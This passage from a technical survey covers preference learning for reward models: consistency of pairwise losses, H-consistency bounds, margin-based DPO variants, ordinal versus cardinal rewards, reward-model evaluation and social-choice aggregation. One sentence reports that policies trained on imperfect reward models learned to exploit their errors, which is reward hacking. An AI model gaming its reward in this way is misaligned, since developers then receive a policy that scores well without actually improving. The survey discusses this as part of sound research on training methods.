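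When the model is wrong, the two consistent methods can produce different orders. Suppose 45% of annotators rank three responses A, B, C, another 27.5% rank them B, C, A, and the other 27.5% rank them C, B, A. Training on all pairs sorts by average win rate and gives the order B, A, C. The K-wise likelihood gives B, C, A, which places C above A, as 55% of annotators do.

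## Do the guarantees hold for a restricted class of models?

Classical consistency assumes that training can choose any function, so *Fundamental Novel Consistency Theory* (Zhong, 2025) considers it irrelevant for a restricted class, such as linear models. Zhong cites experiments by Long and Servedio (2013) in which classically inconsistent losses suited to the class did much better than a consistent loss. H-consistency bounds offer a guarantee for the class in use, but in ranking this guarantee fails for linear models and neural networks with bounded weights because of pairs of nearly identical items. The failure matters less for training than some of the papers suggest.

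### H-consistency bounds

Awasthi, Mao and colleagues (2022), in *H-Consistency Bounds for Surrogate Loss Minimizers*, introduced the guarantee. An H-consistency bound for a class H has the form

excess error + M_error ≤ f(excess loss + M_loss)

and must hold for every model in H and every data distribution. Here we measure both excesses against the best model in H, not against the best possible function. The function f is non-decreasing, and a useful f is close to zero when its argument is.

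The two M terms are minimizability gaps. M_loss is the expected loss of the best single model in H minus the average loss that would result if the best model in H could be chosen separately for each pair. *A Universal Growth Rate for Learning with Smooth Surrogate Losses* (2024) shows that, if H contains a best model, the gap is at most ε exactly when some model in H has an expected loss within ε of that average.

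In classification, the minimizability gap vanishes when H contains every function, but in ranking it can remain because each item has only one score. For the class of all scoring functions, the gap is 0.0022 in the earlier example with three 60% win rates, the amount that using one score per item adds to the average loss. In Duchi and colleagues' 100-comparison example, the gap is 0.0352. The scores that minimize the logistic loss there have no excess loss but put items 2 and 3 in the wrong order. The bound still holds because f(t) is √(2t) for this class, so a gap of 0.0352 allows an excess error of up to 0.27.

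The minimizability gap excludes error caused by the model class's limits on individual pairs. Suppose the data contain one pair, the better item wins 90% of the time, and no model in the class H can separate the two scores by more than 1. The lowest expected logistic loss in H is 0.413, while an unrestricted model could reach 0.325. The approximation error is therefore 0.088, but the minimizability gap is zero.

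### Why the bounds fail for ranking

Mao, Mohri and Zhong (2023), in *H-Consistency Bounds for Pairwise Misranking Loss Surrogates*, showed that ranking has no meaningful bound of this kind for linear models or neural networks, with either general comparisons or yes-or-no labels. Mohri and Zhong (2026), in *Mind the Gap*, extended the result to language models trained on preferences. They assume that the class includes a model that scores everything 0, and that for any pair, it includes models that rank the pair in either order. They also assume that for any ε above zero, there is a pair whose scores no model in the class can separate by more than ε.

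Linear models with bounded weights meet the last condition. If the weight vector has length at most 10, two items whose features are 0.001 apart get scores at most 0.01 apart. The proof uses such a pair:

1. Let the data consist of this one pair, and let judges always prefer the second item. Some model in the class orders the pair correctly, so the lowest ranking error is 0. Both minimizability gaps are zero because there is only one pair.
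2. The zero function gives the two items the same score. Mohri and Zhong count a tie as a preference for the first item, so the zero function has a ranking error of 1.
3. Its logistic loss is log 2, or 0.693. The best model in the class has a lead of at most ε, so its loss is at least log(1 + exp(−ε)). With ε = 0.01, this is 0.688, and the zero function's excess loss is at most 0.005.
4. The bound therefore requires f(0.005) to be at least 1. Choosing ever closer pairs gives the same requirement for ever smaller excess losses. If f is continuous at zero and non-decreasing, it must be at least 1 everywhere.

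Since the ranking error can't exceed 1, the bound gives no information. The proof assumes only that the loss is non-increasing and continuous at zero, so it also covers the hinge and exponential losses.

The result does not depend on the tie. If a tie counts as half an error, as in AUC, the zero function shows only that f must be at least 1/2. But the class also contains a model that gives the preferred item a slightly lower score. That model has a ranking error of 1 under either convention, and its excess logistic loss is at most ε.

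Some positive results relate one surrogate loss to another. In their work on enhanced bounds, Mao and colleagues bound RankBoost's excess loss by AdaBoost's, with a factor that depends on the model. They prove a similar result for logistic regression and its pairwise version, and show that none exists for the hinge loss. These results don't bound the ranking error itself.

### Leaving out close pairs

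One remedy changes the measure instead of the training. Mao, Mohri and Zhong (2023), in *Ranking with Abstention*, let the system decline to order two items whose features are within a distance γ of each other, at a fixed cost c. Every model pays the same cost on these pairs, so only the other pairs affect the excess error. For linear models with weights of length at most W and the hinge loss, the bound is then

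excess error ≤ excess loss / min(Wγ, 1)

when both gaps are zero. With W = 10 and γ = 0.05, the excess error is at most twice the excess loss. With γ = 0.001, the factor is 100.

They tested this by training an image network with RankBoost's exponential loss to order CIFAR-10 pictures by class number. It misordered 8.33% of 10,000 test pairs. With a threshold of γ = 0.7 and a penalty of 0.1 for each pair left out, the average penalty was 8.25%. This gain is smaller than the standard deviation over three runs (0.15 points). The results for different penalties imply that this threshold left out about 7% of pairs as too close, and that the network had misordered about 11% of those, compared with 8% of the rest.

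### Requiring a score gap

Mohri and Zhong change the training instead. They focus on direct preference optimization (DPO), the method that Wills and colleagues study. DPO uses the logistic loss, and a response's score depends on how much more probable the trained model makes it than the original model did.

They first consider classes in which every model separates every pair by at least γ. The excess error under the logistic loss is then at most the excess loss divided by γ, if the gaps are zero. But a continuous model can't change its preference between two responses as the prompt varies without passing through a tie, so few useful models qualify. They therefore put the required gap, or margin, into the loss:

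log(1 + exp(γ − (s_chosen − s_rejected)))

If the scores in every pair differ by at least a margin γ, a misordered pair has a logistic loss of at least log(1 + exp(γ)), so the ranking error is at most the average loss divided by that number. The bound on the excess error has an additional term for how far the class falls short of the margin.

That term brings the original problem back. In the one-pair example with ε = 0.01 and γ = 1, the zero function has a loss of 1.313 and the best model has a loss of 1.306. The added term is 1.306/1.313, or 0.994, and the full bound is again 1. The new loss is also a continuous, non-increasing function of the score difference, so the negative theorem applies to it. Mohri and Zhong describe a margin as necessary and sufficient for consistency, but their proof of sufficiency holds only for the strict version.

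A fixed margin also forces the model to give different scores to responses that mean the same thing. Structure-aware DPO (SA-DPO) therefore sets each pair's margin to a constant times the distance between the two responses, such as the distance between their embeddings (vectors that represent meaning). This requires the smallest score gap for the closest pairs, although these pairs cause the negative result. The theorem for varying margins also divides each pair's loss by the loss when the two scores tie, but the SA-DPO objective omits this weight.

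Varying margins can reverse an order that plain logistic training gets right. Suppose the Bradley–Terry model holds, responses A, B and C have true rewards of 1.1, 1.0 and 0, and all pairs appear equally often. If A is between B and C in meaning, the margins might be 0.5 for A–B and A–C, and 1.8 for B–C. Minimizing the loss then gives scores of 1.82, 1.98 and 0, because B's large margin over C raises its score above A's. The mistake is small, since judges prefer A to B only 52.5% of the time, but more data would not correct it.

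### Losses with heavier tails

Mohri and Zhong also recommend losses that grow faster than the logistic loss when a pair is in the wrong order. They call these heavier-tailed. Their argument concerns models that can't reach the margin. If the largest possible lead is K and the margin γ is larger, even a model that orders every pair correctly has a positive loss. The ranking error that the loss still allows is φ(K − γ)/φ(−γ), where φ is the loss without the margin. The second column of the table gives this ratio for K = 1 and γ = 2:

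| Loss | All labels agree with the model's order | 30% of labels contradict it |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic | 0.62 | 0.86 |
| Hinge | 0.67 | 0.87 |
| Squared hinge | 0.44 | **0.84** |
| Cubic hinge | **0.30** | 0.92 |

When the model contradicts no labels, the cubic hinge gives the tightest bound, and Mohri and Zhong base their preference on this comparison. The last column repeats the calculation for a model that leads by 1 on every pair but disagrees with 30% of the labels. The cubic hinge then gives the loosest bound because it penalizes each contradicted label heavily, so the advantage of heavier tails depends on clean labels.

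### The experiments

Mohri and Zhong compared SA-DPO with DPO and with SimPO, which uses a fixed margin and drops the comparison with the original model. They fine-tuned Llama-3-8B on 20,000 comparisons from UltraFeedback, and Qwen2.5-7B on Argilla DPO-Mix-7k. They tuned SimPO's margin to 0.7 in the Argilla experiment and scaled SA-DPO's margins to the same average. To compare easy and hard cases, they split the test pairs at the median distance between the responses. The table shows the share of test pairs in the correct order, averaged over five runs:

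| Test pairs | DPO | SimPO | SA-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback, distinct | 76.6% | 78.0% | **79.0%** |
| UltraFeedback, similar | 71.6% | 72.2% | **73.4%** |
| UltraFeedback, most ambiguous 20% | 59.0% | 65.0% | **70.0%** |
| Argilla, distinct | 77.4% | 78.7% | **79.8%** |
| Argilla, similar | 72.7% | 73.3% | **74.6%** |

SA-DPO leads SimPO by just over one point in most rows, with standard deviations of up to 0.6 points. The largest gain is on the most ambiguous pairs, where SA-DPO's loss differs least from DPO's, so the margin on those pairs can't directly explain the gain. The gain may come from how the margins on other pairs change the model.

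On the Qwen model, DPO met a target score gap on 58.0% of test pairs, SimPO on 63.0% and SA-DPO on 72.3%. This confirms that SA-DPO widens score gaps, as it trains the model to do, but a wider gap doesn't imply a better order. In a test of generated text on 200 prompts, the SA-DPO model won 58.5% of comparisons with the DPO model, judged by another model, PairRM. With so few prompts, the 95% interval is wide, from about 52% to 65%.

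Two smaller experiments are harder to interpret. On 100 pairs of nearly identical responses, DPO's training loss stalled at 0.17 while SA-DPO's fell to 0.003. But SA-DPO separated the responses more (a score gap of 6.3, against 1.7), although it is designed to require less separation. In a test of heavier tails on Anthropic's human comparisons, the logistic loss reached 71.6% accuracy, a squared loss 94.5% and the cubic hinge 99.7%. Since people often disagree about such pairs, 99.7% probably reflects memorized labels.

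### What a failed bound means for training

The negative theorem chooses the data after the class of models is fixed, and puts all the weight on the pair that the class handles worst. With fixed data, a bound may exist. Suppose that the labels are certain and that, for each pair in the data, some model in the class can separate the scores by at least g. A misordered or tied pair then costs at least log 2 − log(1 + exp(−g)) more than the lowest loss for that pair. If the minimizability gap is zero and the excess loss is 0.02, this gives:

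| Reachable score gap g | Extra loss from a tie | Largest possible ranking error |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.005 | no limit |
| 0.1 | 0.049 | 41% |
| 1 | 0.380 | 5.3% |
| 3 | 0.645 | 3.1% |

If 5% of the pairs are too close to reach the required gap, they can add at most 5 percentage points to the error.

The theorem also requires a class whose scores are bounded. Mohri and Zhong argue that language models qualify because they are continuous, but a single bound must hold for every model in the class. If training can multiply the scores by any constant, it can make the score gap arbitrarily large for any pair it can order. Mohri and Zhong prove that logistic training then succeeds on a finite set of pairs with deterministic, non-contradictory labels, and they describe language models as having unbounded outputs when they analyse the margin. Limited training time keeps scores bounded in practice,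 so the theorem is still relevant, but how closely it fits a real model is an empirical question.

The counterexample also fails when the Bradley–Terry model holds and the class contains the true reward. Mohri and Zhong prove that the minimizability gap of the logistic loss is zero in this case. The gap is also zero in the counterexample, but here the best model in the class is the best of all functions, so the √(2Δ) bound applies without any margin. For example, if no model in the class can separate two responses by more than 0.01, the true reward cannot either. Judges then prefer the better response at most 50.25% of the time, and misordering the pair adds at most half a percentage point to the expected error.

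Mohri and Zhong also claim in their abstract that minimizing the surrogate loss to zero can leave the ranking error arbitrarily high. With the logistic loss, this is true only of the excess loss. The ranking error is at most about 1.44 times the loss itself, which stays near 0.69 in the counterexample.

The theorem shows that a loss close to the best the class can reach is no evidence about the order of very similar responses. Developers who care about such pairs, for instance two solutions that differ in one digit, need to measure accuracy on them separately. The theorem does not show that training ends at the wrong order. In the counterexample, the model with the lowest loss orders the pair correctly, and the gradient at the zero function points towards that model.

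## Does a reward model need correct probabilities or only the correct order?

The answer depends on how developers use the scores. If they generate several responses to a prompt and keep the highest-scoring one, only the order matters. If they use the scores to train a language model by reinforcement learning, the gaps between scores matter too, so a reward model that orders responses perfectly can give worse results than one that makes some ordering mistakes.

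### Order consistency

Sun and colleagues argue that the Bradley–Terry model does more than reward modelling requires. Neural classifiers are often overconfident, but people still use them because they pick the right label. In the same way, a reward model may only need to put responses in the right order. Let r be the true reward and r̂ the learned one. For any two responses a and b, the requirement is

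(r̂(a) − r̂(b)) × (r(a) − r(b)) > 0

If a reward model orders every pair of responses correctly, including pairs that answer different prompts, the learned reward is a strictly increasing function of the true reward r, so exp(r) or r³ would do as well as r. Comparisons within one prompt can't determine the order across prompts, because adding a constant to all of one prompt's scores leaves those comparisons unchanged.

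Nobody observes the true reward, so Sun and colleagues measure order consistency as the probability that the model's order agrees with an annotator's label on a random pair. They assume that annotators are right with a probability ξ, which rises from 1/2 towards 1 as the gap in true reward grows. The Bradley–Terry and Thurstone models are both special cases. Their proposition then connects agreement with the labels to agreement with the true reward:

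1. Suppose the model agrees with the labels on at least a share 1 − δε of pairs, where ε is below 3/20.
2. A non-negative quantity with a small average can rarely be large (Markov's inequality). So the model's rate of disagreement with the labels reaches ε for at most a share δ of the reward gaps.
3. Suppose also that ξ is at least √(ε² + 1 − 3ε) + ε, except on a share κ of pairs.
4. The model's order then matches the true reward on at least a share 1 − 4ε − κ − δ of pairs.

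These conditions are hard to meet. With ε = 0.05 and δ = 0.1, the model must match 99.5% of the labels and annotators must be right at least 97.3% of the time. Even then, the guarantee is only 70%, minus κ. On new pairs, no model can match the labels more often than the annotators are right, because it can't predict which labels are mistakes. If annotators err 5% of the time, the best choice of ε and δ gives a guarantee of at most 11%.

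Agreement with noisy labels does lead to the correct order, and a simpler argument gives a much better bound than the published one. The model's order is correct whenever it agrees with a correct label. If it disagrees with 5% of the labels and 5% of the labels are wrong, it orders at least 90% of pairs correctly. The calculation for binary classification gives an even tighter bound. If annotators label a pair correctly with probability ξ, misordering that pair lowers the expected agreement by 2ξ − 1. So if annotators are right at least 75% of the time on every pair, a model that is 2 percentage points below the best possible agreement misorders at most 4% of pairs.

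### A classifier instead of a pairwise loss

If only the order matters, a reward model can be trained with other losses. Sun and colleagues split each comparison into two examples, the response that won and the response that lost. They train a binary classifier on these examples and use its log-odds as the reward. The resulting order can disagree with a label only if the classifier gets at least one of the two responses wrong, so the disagreement rate is at most the sum of the classifier's error rates on winning and losing responses.

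With unlimited data, this classifier learns each response's win rate against its rivals. If the Bradley–Terry model holds and every pair of responses to a prompt is compared equally often, the win rate increases with the true reward. The classifier then orders the responses correctly, much as training on single items gave the correct order for relevance labels, but it changes the gaps between them. For example, three responses with true rewards of 0, 1.5 and 2 have win rates of 15%, 60% and 75%. The classifier scores the second and third 2.12 and 2.84 above the first, instead of 1.5 and 2.

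Sun and colleagues compared the two approaches on Anthropic's "helpful" and "harmless" datasets, with responses from Gemma 2B, Gemma 7B, Llama 3 8B and a fine-tuned version of each. An existing reward model served as the true reward. Simulated annotators labelled each pair correctly with probability σ(βΔr), where Δr is the gap in true reward and a lower β means more mistakes. The three reward models they compared were small and took fixed text embeddings as input. They were a network trained with the pairwise logistic loss, the same kind of network trained as a classifier, and a classifier made of boosted trees.

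The experiments included more than 12,000 runs across six noise levels, four dataset sizes, three ways of choosing pairs and five random seeds. In each run, the reward model picked the response it scored highest out of 500 for each test prompt, and the outcome measured was the improvement in true reward.

| Setting | Result |
|---|---|
| 40,000 comparisons, β = 1 | Classifiers generally ahead |
| Under 10% of labels wrong | Pairwise loss ahead |
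| Up to 38% of labels wrong | Classifiers lose less accuracy |
| 5,000 to 40,000 comparisons, β = 1 | Classifiers ahead at every size |
| Pairs from different prompts | Better than pairs from the same prompt |
| Same prompt, middle two of ten responses | Often no useful reward model; pairs from different prompts help a lot |
| Same prompt, best and worst of ten responses | Pairs from different prompts add little |

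The simulated labels follow the Bradley–Terry model exactly, so minimizing the pairwise loss would give the correct order with unlimited data and a flexible enough network. The classifiers' lead must therefore come from the limited data, the small models or the settings, which Sun and colleagues left at one default for all runs.

Pairing responses to different prompts helps because their rewards are further apart on average, which makes the labels more reliable. When two responses to one prompt have normally distributed rewards with standard deviation 1 and β is 1, annotators label only 67.5% of pairs correctly. Sun and colleagues prove that mixing prompts can't lower this share if every prompt's reward distribution has the same symmetric, single-peaked shape. But the simulated annotator scores everything on one scale. A person would have to decide whether a good poem is better than a mediocre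 answer about tax, which may be harder than the simulation assumes.

These experiments can't show that the order is enough for reinforcement learning, because picking the best of 500 responses uses only the order. Sun and colleagues chose this test partly because fine-tuning a language model for each of the 12,000 runs would have cost too much.

### When the gaps matter

Reinforcement learning from human feedback usually maximizes the average reward minus a penalty for moving away from a reference policy, the language model as it was before this training. The penalty is λ times the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how much the probabilities of the responses have changed. At the optimum, moving a little probability from one response to another can't change the total. This requires r(y) − λ log(π(y)/π_ref(y)) to be the same for every response y, so

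π(y) is proportional to π_ref(y) × exp(r(y)/λ)

Suppose three responses are equally likely under the reference policy and λ is 1. With rewards of 0, 1.5 and 2, the trained policy gives them probabilities of 8%, 35% and 57%. With rewards of 0, 1.5 and 10, which have the same order, the third response gets more than 99.9%. Adding a constant to all the rewards doesn't change the policy, and multiplying them all by a positive constant has the same effect as dividing λ by it. A developer can therefore correct an overall error of scale by tuning λ, but that can't undo the change in this example, because the gap between the second and third rewards grew while the gap between the first and second stayed the same.

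The same example shows that the order of the responses doesn't determine the order of the policies. A policy that picks the best or the worst response with equal chance averages 1 under the first set of rewards and 5 under the second. A policy that always picks the middle response averages 1.5 under both. If a policy could pick the best response every time, it would be optimal under both, and the order would be enough. The gaps between rewards matter because the KL penalty, the limits of the model or a short training run force a compromise.

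Compromises also arise between prompts, since one network has to answer all of them. In *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, Whitfill and Slocum (2025) followed 100 validation examples during a DPO run. The overall loss fell, but the loss on 27% of the prompts ended higher than it began.

They prove that two reward functions rank all policies the same way exactly when

r₁(x, y) = a × r₂(x, y) + b(x)

where a is a positive number that is the same for every prompt x, and b(x) can differ between prompts. Cubing the reward, which order consistency allows, is therefore not harmless.

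They also prove that no algorithm can always find the best model from data that record only which response is better. Suppose there are two candidate models, one better on a medical prompt and the other on a prompt about style. Two developers agree about which response is better on each prompt, but one cares more about medicine and the other about style. Their data are identical, so the algorithm gives both developers the same model, which is wrong for one of them.

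### What win rates can measure

This theorem assumes that the better response always wins. When annotators are noisy, the win rates contain more information than the order. If the Bradley–Terry model holds, logistic training recovers the true rewards from these rates, up to one constant per prompt, which Whitfill and Slocum's formula allows. The fitted probabilities also distinguish a near tie from a clear win. Training a classifier on single responses distorts these gaps, and so does adding a margin to the loss, as Mohri and Zhong propose.

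Whitfill and Slocum object that win rates measure how sure people are, not how much the difference matters. Fixing an obvious spelling mistake and removing dangerous medical advice might each produce a response that beats the original nearly every time, and the Bradley–Terry model would then give the two improvements the same value. Whitfill and Slocum also point out that real datasets usually contain only one comparison of any two responses. This second objection is less serious, because a reward model learns from many similar pairs, and Sun and colleagues prove that under some smoothness assumptions its reward differences converge to the true ones.

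Large reward gaps are hard to measure even if the model is right. When two rewards differ by 8.5, the worse response wins about once in 4,900 comparisons. When they differ by 6, it wins about once in 400. A few hundred comparisons can't reliably tell these gaps apart. Sun and colleagues' error bound also grows with the gap, because it divides the error in the predicted probability p by p(1 − p), which multiplies the error by 4 when p is 50% and by 101 when p is 99%. They therefore recommend comparing responses that are fairly close in reward. But they also recommend comparing responses to different prompts, which widens the gaps. Pairs that are far apart in reward give cleaner labels for learning the order but less information about the scale.

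### Asking annotators how much better

One way to address these problems is to collect different data. For more than 25,000 pairs of responses, Whitfill and Slocum asked annotators how much they would pay to replace one response with the other. Annotators reported that each pair took 6–10% longer than a plain choice. The researchers then train the reward model by least squares, so that the difference between two scores matches the stated amount. Their DPO version, CDPO, works the same way.

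In the first test, annotators chose between two models that differed on only three prompts, few enough for a person to judge the models as a whole. CDPO's choice matched the annotator's in 90% of 401 cases, against 83% for DPO. In the second test, an existing reward model supplied the exact reward gap to CDPO and only the winner to DPO, and CDPO reached a 50% higher average reward. This is an upper estimate of the benefit, since no annotator could supply such exact gaps.

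The third test used the real amounts:

| Measure | DPO | CDPO |
|---|---|---|
| Agrees with the preferred response | 51.1% | 51.6% |
| Same, weighted by willingness to pay | 52.8% | 56.7% |
| Same, differences of substance only | 44.8% | 47.2% |
| Same, differences of style only | 66.7% | 55.6% |
| Wins against GPT-4 on Arena-Hard | 3.8% | 5.9% |

CDPO orders about as many pairs correctly as DPO, but it orders more of the important pairs correctly, as the argument predicts. The gains are modest, and both models lose to GPT-4 in nearly every comparison.

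Some of the other evidence against the Bradley–Terry model is weaker. Whitfill and Slocum found that the stated amounts are more concentrated around the middle than a logistic distribution, which they take as a violation of the model. But the model assumes a logistic distribution for the noise in judging one pair, not for the reward gaps across pairs. Whitfill and Slocum also report that their cardinal model predicted the amounts with 56% less squared error than the ordinary model, but only the cardinal model was trained on such amounts. The amounts are also only what people said they would pay, not what they actually paid.

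### Predicting a distribution of ratings

*Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) keeps the usual comparisons and changes the output of the reward model. Instead of one score, the model gives a probability to each rating on a fixed scale. The probability that response c beats response r is the chance that a rating drawn for c is higher than one drawn for r:

P(c beats r) = Σ_s p_c(s) × [total probability that r is rated below s]

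Training minimizes the negative logarithm of this probability. The Bradley–Terry model is the special case in which ratings are continuous and follow a Gumbel distribution of fixed shape. A wide distribution can indicate that the rating is uncertain, and one with two peaks can indicate that annotators disagree. An optional second step uses labels of "good", "normal" or "bad" to tie the ratings to absolute quality.

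Averaged over three benchmarks, a 32-billion-parameter version scored 68.5, or 68.9 with the quality labels. A Bradley–Terry reward model with 27 billion parameters scored 64.3. The two models also differ in size and base language model, so the new loss may explain only part of the gap. The benchmarks mostly measure whether a model chooses the better response, so they don't show whether the extra probabilities are useful.

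The formula also counts only strict wins. If the model is certain that both responses deserve a 7, it gives neither any chance of winning, and the loss is infinite whichever one the annotator chose. Training therefore discourages the model from being confident that two responses are equally good, which may explain some of the width of its distributions. Without the quality labels, the training data still record only which response won, so Whitfill and Slocum's theorem applies to this method too.

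### Does accuracy predict a good policy?

Developers usually judge a reward model by its pairwise accuracy, the share of test pairs that it puts in the right order. If the order were all that mattered, accuracy should predict how good the trained policy will be. Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, trained ten reward models on data with different shares of flipped labels and let each one in turn play the true reward. Frick, Li and colleagues (2024), in *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, used nine published reward models to train copies of Llama 3.1 8B and collected 12,190 human votes on the results. Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025), in *RewardBench 2*, built a benchmark in which a reward model has to find the one correct response among four, and compared scores on it with results on other tasks. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes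 a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, compared six reward models, one of them with a perfect order. In the table, PPO and RLOO are reinforcement learning methods:

| Study | Reward models | Use of the scores | Correlation of accuracy with policy quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malik and colleagues | 113 | Best of 16 responses | 0.87 |
| Wen and colleagues | 10 | Best of n responses | 0.75 |
| Frick and colleagues | 9 | Choosing pairs for DPO | 0.77 |
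| Wen and colleagues | 10 | PPO | 0.64 |
| Malik and colleagues | 17 | PPO | Rough signal, only among weak models |
| Razin and colleagues | 6 | RLOO | −0.28 |

Accuracy predicts best in the first three rows, where the method uses only the order. These rows include the DPO study, in which Frick and colleagues used each reward model only to rank 16 responses per prompt. For each training pair, they took the highest-scoring response as the preferred one and a response at a randomly drawn rank as the other.

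The correlations aren't directly comparable because Wen and colleagues deliberately made some models bad, while Frick and colleagues chose nine strong ones. With nine models, a correlation of 0.77 has a 95% interval from about 0.2 to 0.95. The choice of test pairs also matters. In Frick and colleagues' study, accuracy on human votes was the best predictor of the outcome, but scores on RewardBench, an older benchmark, correlated negatively with it.

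Malik and colleagues found that, with PPO, raising a reward model's benchmark score soon stopped improving the policy. Their starting policy averaged 54.1 on nine tasks, and reward models with benchmark scores from 49.8 to 68.5 all brought it to about the same level, near the 60.3 that DPO reached on the same preference data. Reward models built on a different language model from the policy often did not improve it at all, even when they scored highest on the benchmark. Wen and colleagues also saw quite different results from reward models of similar accuracy.

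Razin and colleagues offer an explanation. In policy gradient training, a response becomes more likely in proportion to how far its reward exceeds the policy's average. If the policy's likely responses all have nearly the same reward, training barely changes the policy, even if the reward model orders them perfectly. Razin and colleagues prove that the time needed to raise the reward by a fixed amount is at least proportional to the variance of the rewards to the power −1/3, so dividing the variance by 1,000 raises this minimum time tenfold. However, they also prove that a perfectly accurate reward model is always optimal for picking the best of n responses.

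To test this, they took a strong reward model as the true reward and made a copy with the same order but smaller gaps. They put all the models on a common scale, so that multiplying the rewards by a constant would make no difference. The copy had a variance of 0.11, and a Pythia 2.8B policy trained on it improved much more slowly than policies trained on less accurate models. One of those models ordered only 66% of the policy's own response pairs correctly but had a variance of 0.63. Variance correlated at 0.83 with the gain in true reward after one pass through the data, and an average of variance and accuracy correlated at 0.94.

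However, a reward model with high variance can still be wrong. Razin and colleagues tried four published reward models on several policies. The one with the highest variance raised its own reward the most, but it was inaccurate, and the true reward didn't rise as much. In longer runs on imperfect reward models, the true reward levelled off early and could fall as the policy learned to exploit the errors. The variance also depends on which responses a policy tends to give, so the best reward model for one policy was not always the best for another.

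## What does a reward model learn when annotators disagree?

If annotators want different things, a reward model trained with the pairwise logistic loss learns a compromise between them. As shown earlier, the model ranks responses by win rate if every pair of responses appears equally often, but this ranking can change if some pairs are rare.

Suppose 55% of annotators rank three responses A, B, C and the other 45% rank them B, C, A. Each person is perfectly consistent, and A beats both rivals by a majority. But the pooled comparisons don't fit the Bradley–Terry model. A beats B and C equally often, which under the model means that B and C are equally good, yet everyone prefers B to C. The fitted order depends on which pairs the developer collects:

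| Pairs in the data | Fitted order |
|---|---|
| All three, equally often | B, A, C |
| A–B and A–C | A first, B and C tied |
| A–B and B–C | A, B, C |
| A–C and B–C | B, A, C |

When all three pairs are compared equally often, A wins an average of 1.10 comparisons per round of three, B wins 1.45 and C wins 0.45. The fitted scores are 0.99 for A, 1.52 for B and 0 for C. A ranks first only if B and C are compared less than an eighth as often as each of the other two pairs.

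Pásztor, Kleine Buening and Krause (2025) point out in *Stackelberg Learning from Human Feedback* that any response can come first when majorities form a cycle. In the earlier population, where 40% rank A, B, C, 30% rank B, C, A and 30% rank C, A, B, the top response depends on which pair is left out of the comparisons. A comes first without the A–C pair, B without A–B, and C without B–C.

Putting B first may not be a mistake. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) gives a similar example with five people and three colours, and calls it counterintuitive that red wins when three of the five put blue first. But the other two put blue last, and nobody puts red last. Suppose each annotator in the A, B, C example values their favourite at 1 and their least favourite at 0. A's average value is then 0.55, and B's is higher whenever A's supporters value B at more than 0.18.

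### Hidden context

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) use the term hidden context for anything that affects the labels but is missing from the reward model's input. Examples are the annotator's identity, the instructions they followed, and lapses of attention. *Distributional Preference Learning* extends the link between logistic training and win rates to this setting, and examines when ranking by win rate matches ranking by average utility.

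Their example is a chatbot that advises students on college admissions. Most of its users come from wealthier families and prefer answers that leave out the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. Training on the users' comparisons teaches the chatbot to omit the grant. This is slightly more convenient for most users, but the others miss information they need to afford college.

The win-rate order ignores such differences in importance because it uses only each response's percentile in each annotator's ranking. This also limits the influence of a few annotators with extreme preferences, which may be desirable.

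The two orders agree if hidden context adds independent noise with the same well-behaved distribution to every response. In general, though, no method can recover average utility from comparisons alone. Suppose A is worth 0 to everyone. B is better on average if half the annotators value it at 3 and half at −1, but worse if half value it at 1 and half at −3. The comparisons split evenly in both cases.

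Annotators can also gain by lying. In the A, B, C example, if about two thirds of A's supporters (36% of all annotators) falsely rank C above B, B's expected wins fall to 1.09 and A comes first.

To test a real case, Siththaranjan and colleagues used Anthropic's comparisons, in which some annotators chose the more helpful response and others the more harmless one. They trained reward models on each part and on both together. They then checked whether each model scored a harmful response above a safe one on jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to make a chatbot give a harmful answer.

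Their remedy resembles the rating distributions in the previous section. The model outputs a probability distribution over scores for each response, and ties count as half a win. The developer can then rank responses by a pessimistic score, here the 1st percentile of the distribution:

| Reward model | Training data | Prefers the harmful response | Picks the more helpful response |
|---|---|---|---|
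| Standard | Helpful | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Standard | Harmless | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Standard | Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Distribution, average score | Both | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Distribution, 1st percentile | Both | 13.4% | 66.2% |

The model with score distributions does worse than the standard one when it ranks responses by average score. The improvement comes from penalizing responses whose scores vary widely. This works when the disputed responses are harmful, but it could also penalize an answer that a minority needs. The distributions also help detect disagreement. In a version that uses normal distributions, the text explained 89% of the variation in scores on the helpful data and 77% on the harmless data, but only 53% on both together.

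### How much average value can training lose?

*Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) measures how much average value can be lost when users disagree. It assumes that each user values each response between 0 and 1 and follows a personal Bradley–Terry model, in which a parameter β multiplies the value gaps. A larger β makes choices more decisive. A method's distortion is the worst-case ratio of the best achievable average value to the average value the method achieves.

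Some loss in average value is unavoidable. With β = 5, suppose 20% of users value A at 1 and everything else at 0, while the other 80% value A at 0 and everything else at 0.1. Every pair then splits almost exactly 50–50, so the data provide no basis for choosing A, even though its average value is 0.20 and every other response averages 0.08.

If each user gives one comparison and there are many responses, no method can guarantee a distortion below (β/2)(1 + e^(−β))/(1 − e^(−β)). For the win-rate order, Gölz and colleagues prove an upper limit equal to the square of this number:

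| β | Lowest distortion any method can guarantee | Upper limit for the win-rate order |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.08 | 1.17 |
| 5 | 2.5 | 6.4 |
| 10 | 5.0 | 25 |

The limits are low for small β because, as in the previous section, noisy choices show the size of a preference as well as its direction. Win rates are then nearly proportional to differences in value, so the average win rate rises and falls with the average value.

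Reinforcement learning adds a further problem, because the penalty for moving away from the original model limits which responses the policy can give. If most comparisons involve a response that the policy can hardly ever produce, training fits the other responses' scores mainly to their results against that one, and the order of those other responses can be badly wrong. The distortion can then grow exponentially with β.

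Public leaderboards such as Chatbot Arena also fit a Bradley–Terry model to many users' votes. Gölz and colleagues warn that Chatbot Arena's rankings may depend on which models it pairs, since it shows new and highly ranked models more often.

These are worst cases, and they don't show how much value real training loses. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* cites a 2026 reply whose title calls the standard method "a decent utilitarian aligner".

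### Voting axioms

Social choice theorists, who study how groups combine preferences, judge voting rules by the axioms they satisfy. Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024) apply two of these axioms to reward models in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*. Pareto optimality requires the model to rank one response above another if everyone prefers the first. Pairwise majority consistency requires the model to produce the ranking that agrees with the majority on every pair, if such a ranking exists and the model can represent it.

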